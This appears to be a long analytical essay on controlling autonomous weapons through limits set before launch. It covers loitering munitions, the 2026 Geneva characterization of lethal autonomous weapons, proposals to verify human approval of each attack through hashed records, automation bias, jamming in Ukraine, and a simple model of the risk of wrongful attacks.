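# Controlling Autonomous Weapons by Limits Set Before Launch

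## What it means to control a weapon before launch

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person operating it. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. It entered service in 1980 and needs no operator input between search and firing. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that more than twenty other states have adopted it. Armed forces have so far used Phalanx and similar weapons mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen that use, because it lets weapons recognise more kinds of object in less orderly surroundings.

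A person can control an autonomous weapon by approving each attack or by setting limits before launch. These limits cover what the weapon may attack, where, when and how often, and how it shuts down. States and lawyers disagree about how useful these limits are when nobody monitors the weapon after launch.

### One munition from planning to strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Israel Aerospace Industries makes one called the Harpy, which targets air-defence radars. Sari describes how it works in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy.

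Human control over a Harpy strike begins in design. Designers and operators decide that active hostile radars are lawful targets. They assemble a library of the signals such radars emit and set how closely a signal must match an entry before the munition acts on it. The target class is the kind of object they mean to hit, here air-defence radars. The target profile is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, here an emission that sufficiently resembles a library entry. The weapon responds only to the profile, which may not pick out exactly the objects in the class. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher. Even if everyone agrees that launchers are lawful targets, that doesn't settle whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

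Planners then designate an area for the particular mission, without needing prior intelligence on where any radar in it is. The mission file is the data they load before launch to set the limits for that use. For a loitering munition, it might contain the boundary of the search area, the times at which the search starts and ends, the target profiles in force for the day, and an instruction on what to do if the weapon finds no target. The full set of pre-launch limits on area, time, number of attacks and targets is the engagement envelope. Air defenders use that phrase more narrowly, for the region of airspace that a given gun or missile can physically reach. Pre-launch limits are chosen, and usually allow a much smaller space. A limit on the number of attacks makes no practical difference for a single Harpy, which destroys itself when it strikes, but it matters when a commander launches thirty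 of them or when the weapon is a gun that can fire again.

In flight, the munition orbits, searches for emissions, compares what it detects with the library and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the munition aborts the attack. A person can intervene at this stage only with a working radio link. An operator could then approve or refuse each candidate target, or watch and break off the attack if necessary. Otherwise, the only control is what people put into the design and the mission file.

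The weapon therefore performs only the last step of a long selection process. In NATO's targeting cycle, political guidance first settles which sets of targets planners may consider. Staff then locate and study candidates, test the intelligence behind them, confirm that each is a lawful objective and rank those that remain. Just before an attack, someone must positively identify the object as the one the staff approved. An autonomous weapon takes over this identification, and for a weapon like the Harpy, the staff have approved a class of objects rather than a particular one. Weapons differ in how much of the selection they perform. Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided weapon with a camera in its nose, learns the appearance of target types before a strike, then compares its camera images with them. Its users decide in advance whether it may attack secondary targets. Sari judges that the SPICE-250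 performs more of the selection than the Harpy does, because it uses visual features as a proxy for whatever makes an object a lawful target.

Pre-launch limits can also be very crude. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in 2024 a swarm of ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets, and said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". He was describing his own product, and the drones presumably used some target profile. But by his account, the boundary of the field was nearly the only limit on what the drones attacked, so the lawfulness of the attack depended on the planners being right about who was in the field.

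### Approval, supervision and limits

Real-time approval means a person authorises each attack after the system has found a target and before it strikes. Under supervision, a person watches the system operate and can stop it, but each attack goes ahead unless they do. A pre-launch limit is a restriction people set before activation, which the weapon is meant to be unable to exceed or change.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini rank forms of human control on a five-level scale adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first level, which gives humans the most control, a human selects the targets and starts every attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, a human approves attacks in real time, and at the fourth, a human supervises and can veto them. At the fifth, the program selects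 and attacks targets based on goals that people set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the fifth level outright as incompatible with meaningful human control. They are responding to a position they attribute to the Netherlands, that commanders exercise sufficient control at the planning stage. They find such control of little use against targets of opportunity, which nobody knew of during planning, and deeply problematic where civilians are present.

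The objection is strong, but the scale distinguishes poorly between different pre-launch limits. It puts a munition that may search four square kilometres of open sea for twenty minutes at the same level, the fifth, as one that may roam a province for a week. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider mission, place and manner of operation, but only to decide how much human presence a weapon needs. They accept supervision alone for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, and real-time approval for attacks on objectives that planners have already mapped. In their view, a person must stay involved while the weapon operates, however narrow its limits are.

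Methods of control can be combined, and fielded weapons have long done so. The Dutch peace organisation PAX observes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that older defensive systems combine a simple, fixed target profile of projectiles in the sky with a user on the spot who understands the surroundings and can switch the system off. A loitering munition could likewise carry a boundary and an expiry time in its mission file and still require approval for each strike. If jamming cut its link to the operator, the boundary and expiry time would still apply.

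The most widely useful sorting of these measures comes from a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from what they regard as the core problem. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so the person who activates it does not know or choose the specific target, the moment or the exact place of the force that follows. They distinguish three kinds of control that can reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it:

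- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the type of target and the task, limit the area and duration of operation, constrain the weapon's effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.
- Controls on the environment shape the place in which the weapon operates, for instance by using it only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians out while it is active.
- Controls through human–machine interaction allow a user to supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

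Boulanin and colleagues conclude that law, ethics and military practice together call for combining all three. As a legal standard, they propose that the user must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them as the law requires.

Pre-launch limits belong mainly to the parameters of use, but they depend heavily on the environment. A mission file can hold the coordinates of a field believed to be empty, but it cannot show whether the field is empty or will stay empty. Confirming that and keeping people out require intelligence, warnings and perhaps fences.

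### The characterization agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain arms. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting (2026). According to the AFP story *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), in The Express Tribune, the Dutch foreign minister put the number of countries involved at 128. The report sets out elements for a possible future instrument and is not itself a treaty.

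In paragraph 25, the states define a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be able to identify a target, select it and engage it "in a way that results in loss of life", all "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari quotes and analyses the passage in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk! blog, 2026).

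Before the adoption, the chair read into the record an understanding of how this label applies when people have narrowed the targets in advance. It survives in an automatic United Nations transcript rather than an official one. Under this understanding, a system remains autonomous if people fix a category or class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The case is different if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. A Harpy that searches an area for any hostile radar is thus an autonomous weapon, however carefully its users drew the area and chose the library, but a munition that a crew sends against one battery they have already found may not be.

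States disputed the wording behind this understanding until the last week. The chair's text referred to a "specific group of targets". Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia preferred "group of specific targets", as did the ICRC, according to the transcript of the 31 August debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Bangladesh explained most plainly that the chair's word order could allow a system to pick individual targets within a broader category, and said that human control should extend to the specific targets. South Korea agreed with the chair that the change was redundant, but it seems to affect which weapons the characterization covers. Suppose attackers know that an enemy tank company is hiding in a certain wood but have not located any individual tank, and they launch a munition that would find each vehicle itself. They have determined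 a formation, which is the chair's own example. It would be hard to keep that munition outside the characterization under Bangladesh's wording, but fairly easy under the chair's.

Ireland also worried that an exception for specific targets or groups could become a loophole, because the operator's assessment of them becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. It supported a Brazilian proposal to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. The understanding that the chair read out includes nothing about how long before an attack the attackers may choose the target or group.

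The chair also stressed that the characterization depends on a system's capabilities, regardless of what its designers intended. American policy goes by intended use instead. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Sari cites, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" if its makers or users intend it to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Many munitions could hunt for a whole class of targets on one mission and strike a preselected battery on another. Under the Geneva characterization, the capability to do the first suggests that such a munition is covered, while the exception for specific groups suggests that it is not covered when used for the second. The chair's instruction to read the two together does not make clear which applies.

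Sari's EJIL: Talk! post examines other words, "operating together" and "capable". Earlier drafts, among them the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari reads this as covering only components with a meaningful link to the weapon. It would have excluded a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without that data. The chair held that "operating together" conveys the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may detect a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles may shift with the situation. It may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. The word "capable" broadens the scope further, since a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply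 one with data. The sensor might then need a weapons review, the legal examination of new weapons that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it.

His point about networks also complicates pre-launch limits, which are easiest to picture for a single munition with a single mission file. If the weapon is whatever is connected at the moment, someone must still specify where its limits are kept.

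### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its principles come up repeatedly in arguments about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Objects such as tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, while others become military objectives only through their use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops, then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes.

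Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This judgment depends on the surroundings as much as on the target. A radar on a bare hilltop and the same radar beside a clinic would match the same target profile, but attacking the one beside the clinic could harm more civilians.

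Precautions are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Lawyers differ on whether people can do all this before launch. The ICRC holds that they must, according to Sari's Lieber Institute article. On its view, the user has to be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of operation, and tight limits on both could make that assessment realistic. Sari replies that verification has four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the object in law, and confirming that this object is the one about to be hit. People can classify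 a type of target and build its profile in advance, but they cannot confirm the identity of an object that nobody has yet found. For Sari, the duty to verify therefore continues after launch, and the machine must perform part of it. If Sari is right, even a perfectly chosen engagement envelope leaves some legal work undone. One remedy he considers is to program the weapon to disengage whenever an attack would raise a question beyond its competence, including any expected harm to civilian objects. That is itself a limit set before launch, and it would make the weapon less useful to the military user.

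### The claim about audits

Supporters of pre-launch limits can also argue that such limits are easier to inspect than real-time approval. An inspector can read the mission file before the attack, or afterwards if someone keeps a copy. The file contains the boundary, the expiry time and the permitted target profiles, and the inspector can test whether the munition obeys them. With real-time approval, a log may show that an officer pressed a button at a certain second, but it is much harder to establish whether the officer looked at the image, understood it and could have refused.

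The claim is that people other than those who set the pre-launch limits can check both the limits and the records, whereas real-time approval can't be audited in this way. Either part could be wrong, because approval may leave better evidence than a timestamp, and inspectors may never get to see the mission file. When Türkiye joined the consensus in Geneva, it put on record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

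## Why real-time human approval is hard to verify

Suppose rival states agreed that a person must approve every attack. Each would want to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. The argument that none of them could find out has four premises:

1. The same weapon can attack with or without approval, depending on its software.
2. Approval leaves no trace outside the attacker's own records.
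3. A record that someone gave approval does not show that they exercised judgement.
4. Rivals are unlikely to keep a costly rule if they cannot see each other break it.

If all four hold, a treaty that requires approval would restrain only the states that meant to comply anyway. But each has exceptions. Investigators in Ukraine report physical evidence of drones that attacked without approval. A 2013 proposal would let a state show that it has not rewritten its records, but the doubt about judgement is harder to remove.

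### The same weapon in two modes

A remotely operated armed drone carries cameras, a computer and a flight controller. If it can also recognise and track objects, only its software determines whether it waits for a command before it attacks. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that conversion to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, makes the same point about today's drones, on which lethal autonomy may be "just a setting".

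Inspecting a weapon's software would not reliably show whether it requires real-time human approval. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject such inspections as too intrusive. Even if they agreed and the inspectors found nothing, the owner could load a different version soon afterwards. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, concedes that even clearly written code is hard to interpret, and a state with something to hide could obscure or encrypt it. Pre-launch limits are also software, so verifying them poses a similar problem.

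Arms inspectors normally rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement distinguishes a drone that waits for human approval from one that doesn't. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, weapon mounts and guns. But he thinks it is too late for such a ban, since about 40 countries own armed drones.

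A weapon's hardware still provides some evidence. A weapon with no receiver cannot take an operator's approval in flight. Kallenborn adds that the absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, though its presence would prove little. That test suits weapons that recognise objects with a camera, but it would fail for the Harpy, which responds to radar signals.

Gubrud and Altmann also expected that any state developing potent autonomous weapons would need extensive tests that would be hard to hide. Their expectation is less reassuring now that both sides in the war in Ukraine can test cheap drones in combat.

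### What outsiders can find out

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it crashed into a wall and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that no operator had chosen the final target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, sets out their reasons.

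The Molniya drones that Ukrainian experts examined had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have reached them. About six had flown together, and none was transmitting. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that they carried Nvidia minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are available on resale markets, although Nvidia does not sell them in Russia. The Russians had not encrypted the computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, so the experts could view the terrain images it used for navigation. They said its code showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack. They believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks something to hit, such as a propane tank.

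So approval, or the lack of it, sometimes does leave outside traces. However, the evidence here comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The investigators also had some luck, since several drones failed to explode and the Russians had left a computer readable. Kallenborn warns that advanced military drones may destroy themselves or carry strong encryption.

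A more basic limitation is that wreckage can't show that a human approved an attack, even when it can show that approval was impossible. Finding an antenna in the wreck would not have proved approval, because a drone with a working link can still attack on its own. A state that wanted to cheat could also fit an antenna cheaply.

Radio monitoring has similar gaps. An enemy may detect the transmission used to approve an attack by radio, but a detected signal shows only that a link existed. The absence of a signal does not rule out human approval either. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, describes how some Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming. An operator could approve an attack through the cable without any radio emission.

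Some behaviour also makes individual human approval implausible, such as a weapon reacting faster than a person could or hundreds of drones adapting to events at once. Altmann suggests watching for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could handle. Kallenborn cautions that drones on pre-programmed satellite-navigation routes can look similar. None of these signs would reveal that a single drone, moving at an ordinary speed, attacked a vehicle without human approval.

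The public learned of the 2024 attack near Bakhmut about two years later, and only because Kokhanovskyy talked about it. He told New Scientist that the drones had no video feed or other link, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the report as unconfirmed in August.

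### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann accept that nobody can verify in advance that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode. They propose verifying instead that a person controlled each attack that took place. The attacker would have to be able to produce a record of the approval and show that it is the original.

The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to construct another file with the same hash. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a record without revealing the record, and it cannot later substitute another version unnoticed.

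The scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the commands the operator gives and a video view that includes the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could sit on physical keys without which the weapon will not work.
2. The system cuts out the stretch of data that runs up to and includes the commands to select and engage the target. The state keeps this record.
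3. A device at the station stores a hash of the record with the time of the engagement command. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be open to everyone. They call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".
4. The station sends the identifier over the weapon's own communications link to a second glass box on the weapon. That box also logs when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's data. The command must carry an earlier time than the shot.
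5. Inspectors from an international organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the identifiers. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database would obtain only meaningless strings.
6. If someone questions an attack, the organisation asks the state for the record, computes its hash and compares the result with the deposited one.

If a strike hit an ambulance that the approving officer's screen had shown clearly, the state might want to submit a video with the ambulance erased. The edited file would not match the hash, so the state would have to produce the original or refuse. Refusal would not prove a violation, but it would be conspicuous.

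The choice of hash function matters because the state creates the record itself and might try to prepare two versions in advance, one true and one flattering, with the same hash. With a sound 256-bit function, finding such a pair would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, too many to be feasible. Researchers have produced such pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a treaty would need a way to replace its function when it is no longer secure.

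In his 2024 article, Altmann adds that the organisation could select attacks at random. It might wait until the records no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. He considers the extra cost negligible because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

But a matching hash proves only that a record has not changed since someone computed the hash, not that every attack has a record. If a state launches an unregistered drone with no glass box, inspectors have no hash to compare and perhaps no reason to ask about the attack. The box on the weapon partly solves this problem, since it would log a shot even if no approval had arrived. But it helps only if the state has declared the weapon and inspectors can read the box afterwards.

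Human approval is particularly hard to verify for munitions that destroy themselves when they strike. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station then compute both hashes. This loses much of the benefit of having two boxes, because the weapon's evidence passes through the attacker's equipment and inspectors have no weapon to examine. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need work. This is a large gap, because these weapons are among those for which autonomy is most attractive.

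A hash also doesn't show that the original record was true. A state could feed the console a staged scene, or have a clerk press the button each time the machine had already chosen a target. The glass box would seal that record just as it would a genuine one. Altmann calls for systematic study of cheating and ways to counter it.

Even so, the scheme would let outsiders audit part of real-time approval if the attacker agreed to install the devices and open the records.

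### Whether the approver exercised judgement

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a commander must hold fire unless the commander has enough information to tell combatants from civilians and weigh the expected harm without relying on the machine's own assessment. They contrast this with the Pentagon's directive on autonomy as it stood when they wrote, which required an operator to "select" the target. They found it unclear whether the operator had to place a cursor over the target or could just say "Go", and a log entry might look the same in both cases.

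The usual worry is automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes as relying too much on an automated system, even when evidence contradicts it. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study it through accidents with Tesla's driver assistance and incidents in Boeing and Airbus aircraft and in US Army and Navy air defence. They find that it can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and that training, design and procedures can reduce it.

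Experiments suggest that people vary a good deal in how much they over-rely on AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a preregistered experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified objects in a national security scenario with help from a human or an AI aid. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how competent the researchers had said the aid was also mattered. The participants were members of the public rather than officers, so the result is weak evidence of how often soldiers would wrongly approve an attack, but it does suggest that a short introduction to a system could make an approver less critical of it.

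In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement, and also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to let the AI decide when it was confident and give people the uncertain cases. If that policy were applied to weapons, no person would review an object that the machine had confidently misidentified, such as Sari's ice-cream van. Requiring approval for every attack keeps the review, but the reviewer may pay the least attention when the machine is confidently wrong.

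Human approval can also fail when the machine's data is correct. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain authorised the attack because he believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards his ship. Data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the airliner had been climbing. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, pointed to stress and to crew members who unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The error was nearly the opposite of automation bias, since the crew would have done better to trust the display.

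Investigators in this case could see where the judgement went wrong because they could compare what the system had measured with what the crew reported. A log of the captain's order alone would have shown only that he gave it. The records Gubrud and Altmann propose would preserve much of what the investigators used, including the images on the operator's screen. In 1988, however, the United States held the data and investigated itself, and Iran could not check the recordings independently.

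Reporting from Gaza raises the opposite concern, that people may follow the approval procedure but hardly examine the targets. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* notes that Israel has used AI systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy in its targeting there. Lavender marked people as suspected militants, but officers decided on the strikes, so it was not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that one anonymous intelligence officer had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Other officers may have worked differently. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine targets independently.

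Sealed records could test a claim like that one, because they would show how long each review lasted and what was on the screen. Twenty seconds is too short for any serious check of a person's identity. A five-minute review would not prove that a serious check took place, since the officer might have been looking elsewhere. An auditor with thousands of records could also check how often officers refused, and whether they refused more often when the system was wrong. If an officer approved all of several hundred targets, including some that later proved false, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the officer was checking them carefully. These patterns would be evidence of a unit's habits, but they could not establish what an officer understood before a particular attack.

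### Rules that states keep without inspection

Altmann explains that rival states need verification because one that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon might defeat a more honest one. If they cannot check on each other, even states that intend to comply have a reason to cheat. He quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which judged that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable".

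He also observes that governments have sometimes used the supposed impossibility of verification as a pretext. When the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1999, verification was a major point of dispute. The National Academies published technical studies in 2002 and 2012, and the United States still has not ratified the treaty.

Many rules of war have no verification system. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. States regularly respect these bans anyway. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions provide for reports and inquiries, and a non-governmental monitor does much of the checking.

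These precedents are weaker than they look. A surgeon can often recognise the effects of a forbidden bullet or laser, but cannot tell from a wound whether someone approved the shot. Armed forces also gave up little when they renounced those weapons. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, acknowledges that the military value of autonomy is harder to forgo, but still considers regulation necessary and feasible. Gubrud and Altmann themselves want strong compliance measures for autonomous weapons because the temptation to cheat would be greater.

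Proportionality is a closer parallel. Whether an attack was proportionate depends on what the commander expected at the time, which an enemy usually cannot observe. The rule still binds commanders, and courts can apply it when they obtain orders, messages and testimony. A duty to approve each attack could work the same way. A state's own military lawyers and prosecutors could enforce it without foreign inspectors, and a commander might value it as protection against the weapon's errors. But it could not easily reassure a rival who fears losing a war to an opponent that has secretly switched approval off.

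### When jamming cuts the link

That temptation is strongest when the communications link fails. To approve a target while the weapon is in flight, an operator must receive a usable picture from it and be able to reply. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports that both sides in Ukraine use electronic warfare to disrupt drones. *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Russia had deployed ten large systems to jam Starlink, the satellite service that guides most Ukrainian strike drones, and that Ukraine had destroyed two of them.

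Links can also fail without enemy action. In November the satellite service Starshield extended its speed restrictions to all Ukrainian-controlled territory and the areas along the front. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that after three days, all missions that relied on the service had reportedly failed.

Jamming does not always stop an operator from controlling a drone. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, found that interference with control links had not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, partly because their radios hop between frequencies. The video feed was more vulnerable, and an operator who can still send commands but can no longer see the target has no basis for approving a strike. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, describes Russian long-range attack drones that carry cameras and stay connected through mesh networks, in which drones relay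 signals to one another.

Armed forces can also let the drone finish the attack alone, which leaves no link for a jammer to break. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in June that a growing share of Ukrainian strike drones can lock on to a target without a live connection to a pilot.

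With this kind of autonomy, a person can still choose the target. Horowitz and colleagues describe the Ukrainian TFL-1, which can continue the strike by itself if the link drops after an operator has chosen the target. The operator can then no longer call off the strike, but has already approved it. Until recently, according to Meduza, the stage after target selection was the only one at which either side used machine vision on a large scale.

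Jamming makes approval impossible only if it cuts the link before the weapon has found a target. The weapon must then turn back, crash or choose a target itself. Russia and Ukraine are now both experimenting with weapons that choose their own targets. Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine was testing such systems in Crimea. Drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and Kryzhanivska reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, said that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv stop drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio, but not autonomous ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

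Jamming can also leave gaps in the sealed records. In Gubrud and Altmann's design, the communications link carries the identifier to the weapon immediately after the engagement. If jamming has cut the link by then, the weapon's glass box will hold no identifier even though an operator approved the attack. A state that never asked for approval could therefore blame jamming for the missing identifier. A stricter design could send the identifier first and block the attack until the identifier arrived. That would make the records more reliable, but the weapon could not attack if the link failed before approval, which is when armed forces most want it to act alone.

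## Limits on area, time and number of attacks

A weapon that nobody can reach by radio may repeat a mistake until it runs out of fuel or ammunition. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. A person who approves each attack can stop the harm early by withholding approval. Without such a person, Scharre writes in *Army of None*, only the weapon's range, endurance, sensors and magazine capacity limit the damage. Pre-launch limits on area, time and number of attacks set tighter bounds than these physical ones.

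### A simple model of exposure

A weapon can wrongly attack only what it encounters. A rough estimate of the risk is therefore:

expected wrongful attacks = d × s × T × q

Here d is the number of protected objects, such as cars, buses and ambulances, per square kilometre. The weapon searches s square kilometres per hour for T hours, so it searches s × T square kilometres in total and sees d × s × T protected objects. The chance that it wrongly attacks a protected object it sees is q.

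Jacques (2002) used nearly the same calculation in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* for small American munitions that search for mobile targets. He multiplied the density of objects that could fool the munition by the chance that it attacks one it meets. The result, α, is the expected number of false attacks per square kilometre. If the objects are scattered at random, the chance of searching an area A without any false attack is e<sup>−αA</sup>. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) calculates the search rate by multiplying the munition's speed by the width of the strip its sensor covers. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres per hour and covers a strip 500 metres wide searches 50 square kilometres per hour. Both papers count anything that could fool the sensor, whereas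 d includes only protected objects.

The following example is illustrative and does not describe a real weapon. It takes d as 2, s as 50 and q as 0.001.

| | Half an hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Protected objects seen | 50 | 600 |
| Expected wrongful attacks, if the weapon can keep attacking | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Chance that a single-shot weapon makes a wrongful attack | about 5% | about 45% |
| Expected wrongful attacks by 100 single-shot weapons | about 5 | about 45 |

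A munition that destroys itself in its first attack can attack only once, so its chance of a wrongful attack in six hours is 1 − e<sup>−0.6</sup>, or about 45%, rather than 60%.

The example assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrongful attack does not make another more likely, and that no real target ends the search early. Kish and colleagues derive formulas that allow for real targets. If the single-shot munition would find and attack a real target about every two hours on average, its chance of a wrongful attack in six hours falls from 45% to 16%, because it has usually hit a real target first. The risk is greatest where planners wrongly believe that there are targets, since the munition then spends its whole flight among objects it should not attack.

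The model counts only mistaken attacks. If a munition correctly identifies and attacks a radar beside a clinic, the model records no error, although the attack may be disproportionate.

### Area

A mission file can exclude zones inside its boundary. Boulanin and colleagues suggest excluding schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be.

The size of the permitted area does not appear in the formula. In six hours, the munition in the example searches 300 square kilometres, whether it sweeps a large area once or circles over a small one many times. An area limit therefore works mainly by lowering d. Circling may add less risk than the formula implies, because the munition will often classify the same bus the same way on a second look.

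Suppose the permitted area is 100 square kilometres and contains 200 protected objects, 190 of them in a village that covers four square kilometres. Excluding the village shrinks the area by only 4%, but it lowers the density d from 2 to about 0.1 objects per square kilometre. The expected number of wrongful attacks in six hours of searching then falls from 0.6 to about 0.03. If the planner instead halved the area but left the village inside, d would nearly double, and so would the risk for the same flight time. A smaller area is not necessarily safer, though it is easier for planners to study and watch.

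Jacques similarly expects far fewer false attacks when a munition searches for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than when it searches for a command van around a highway intersection.

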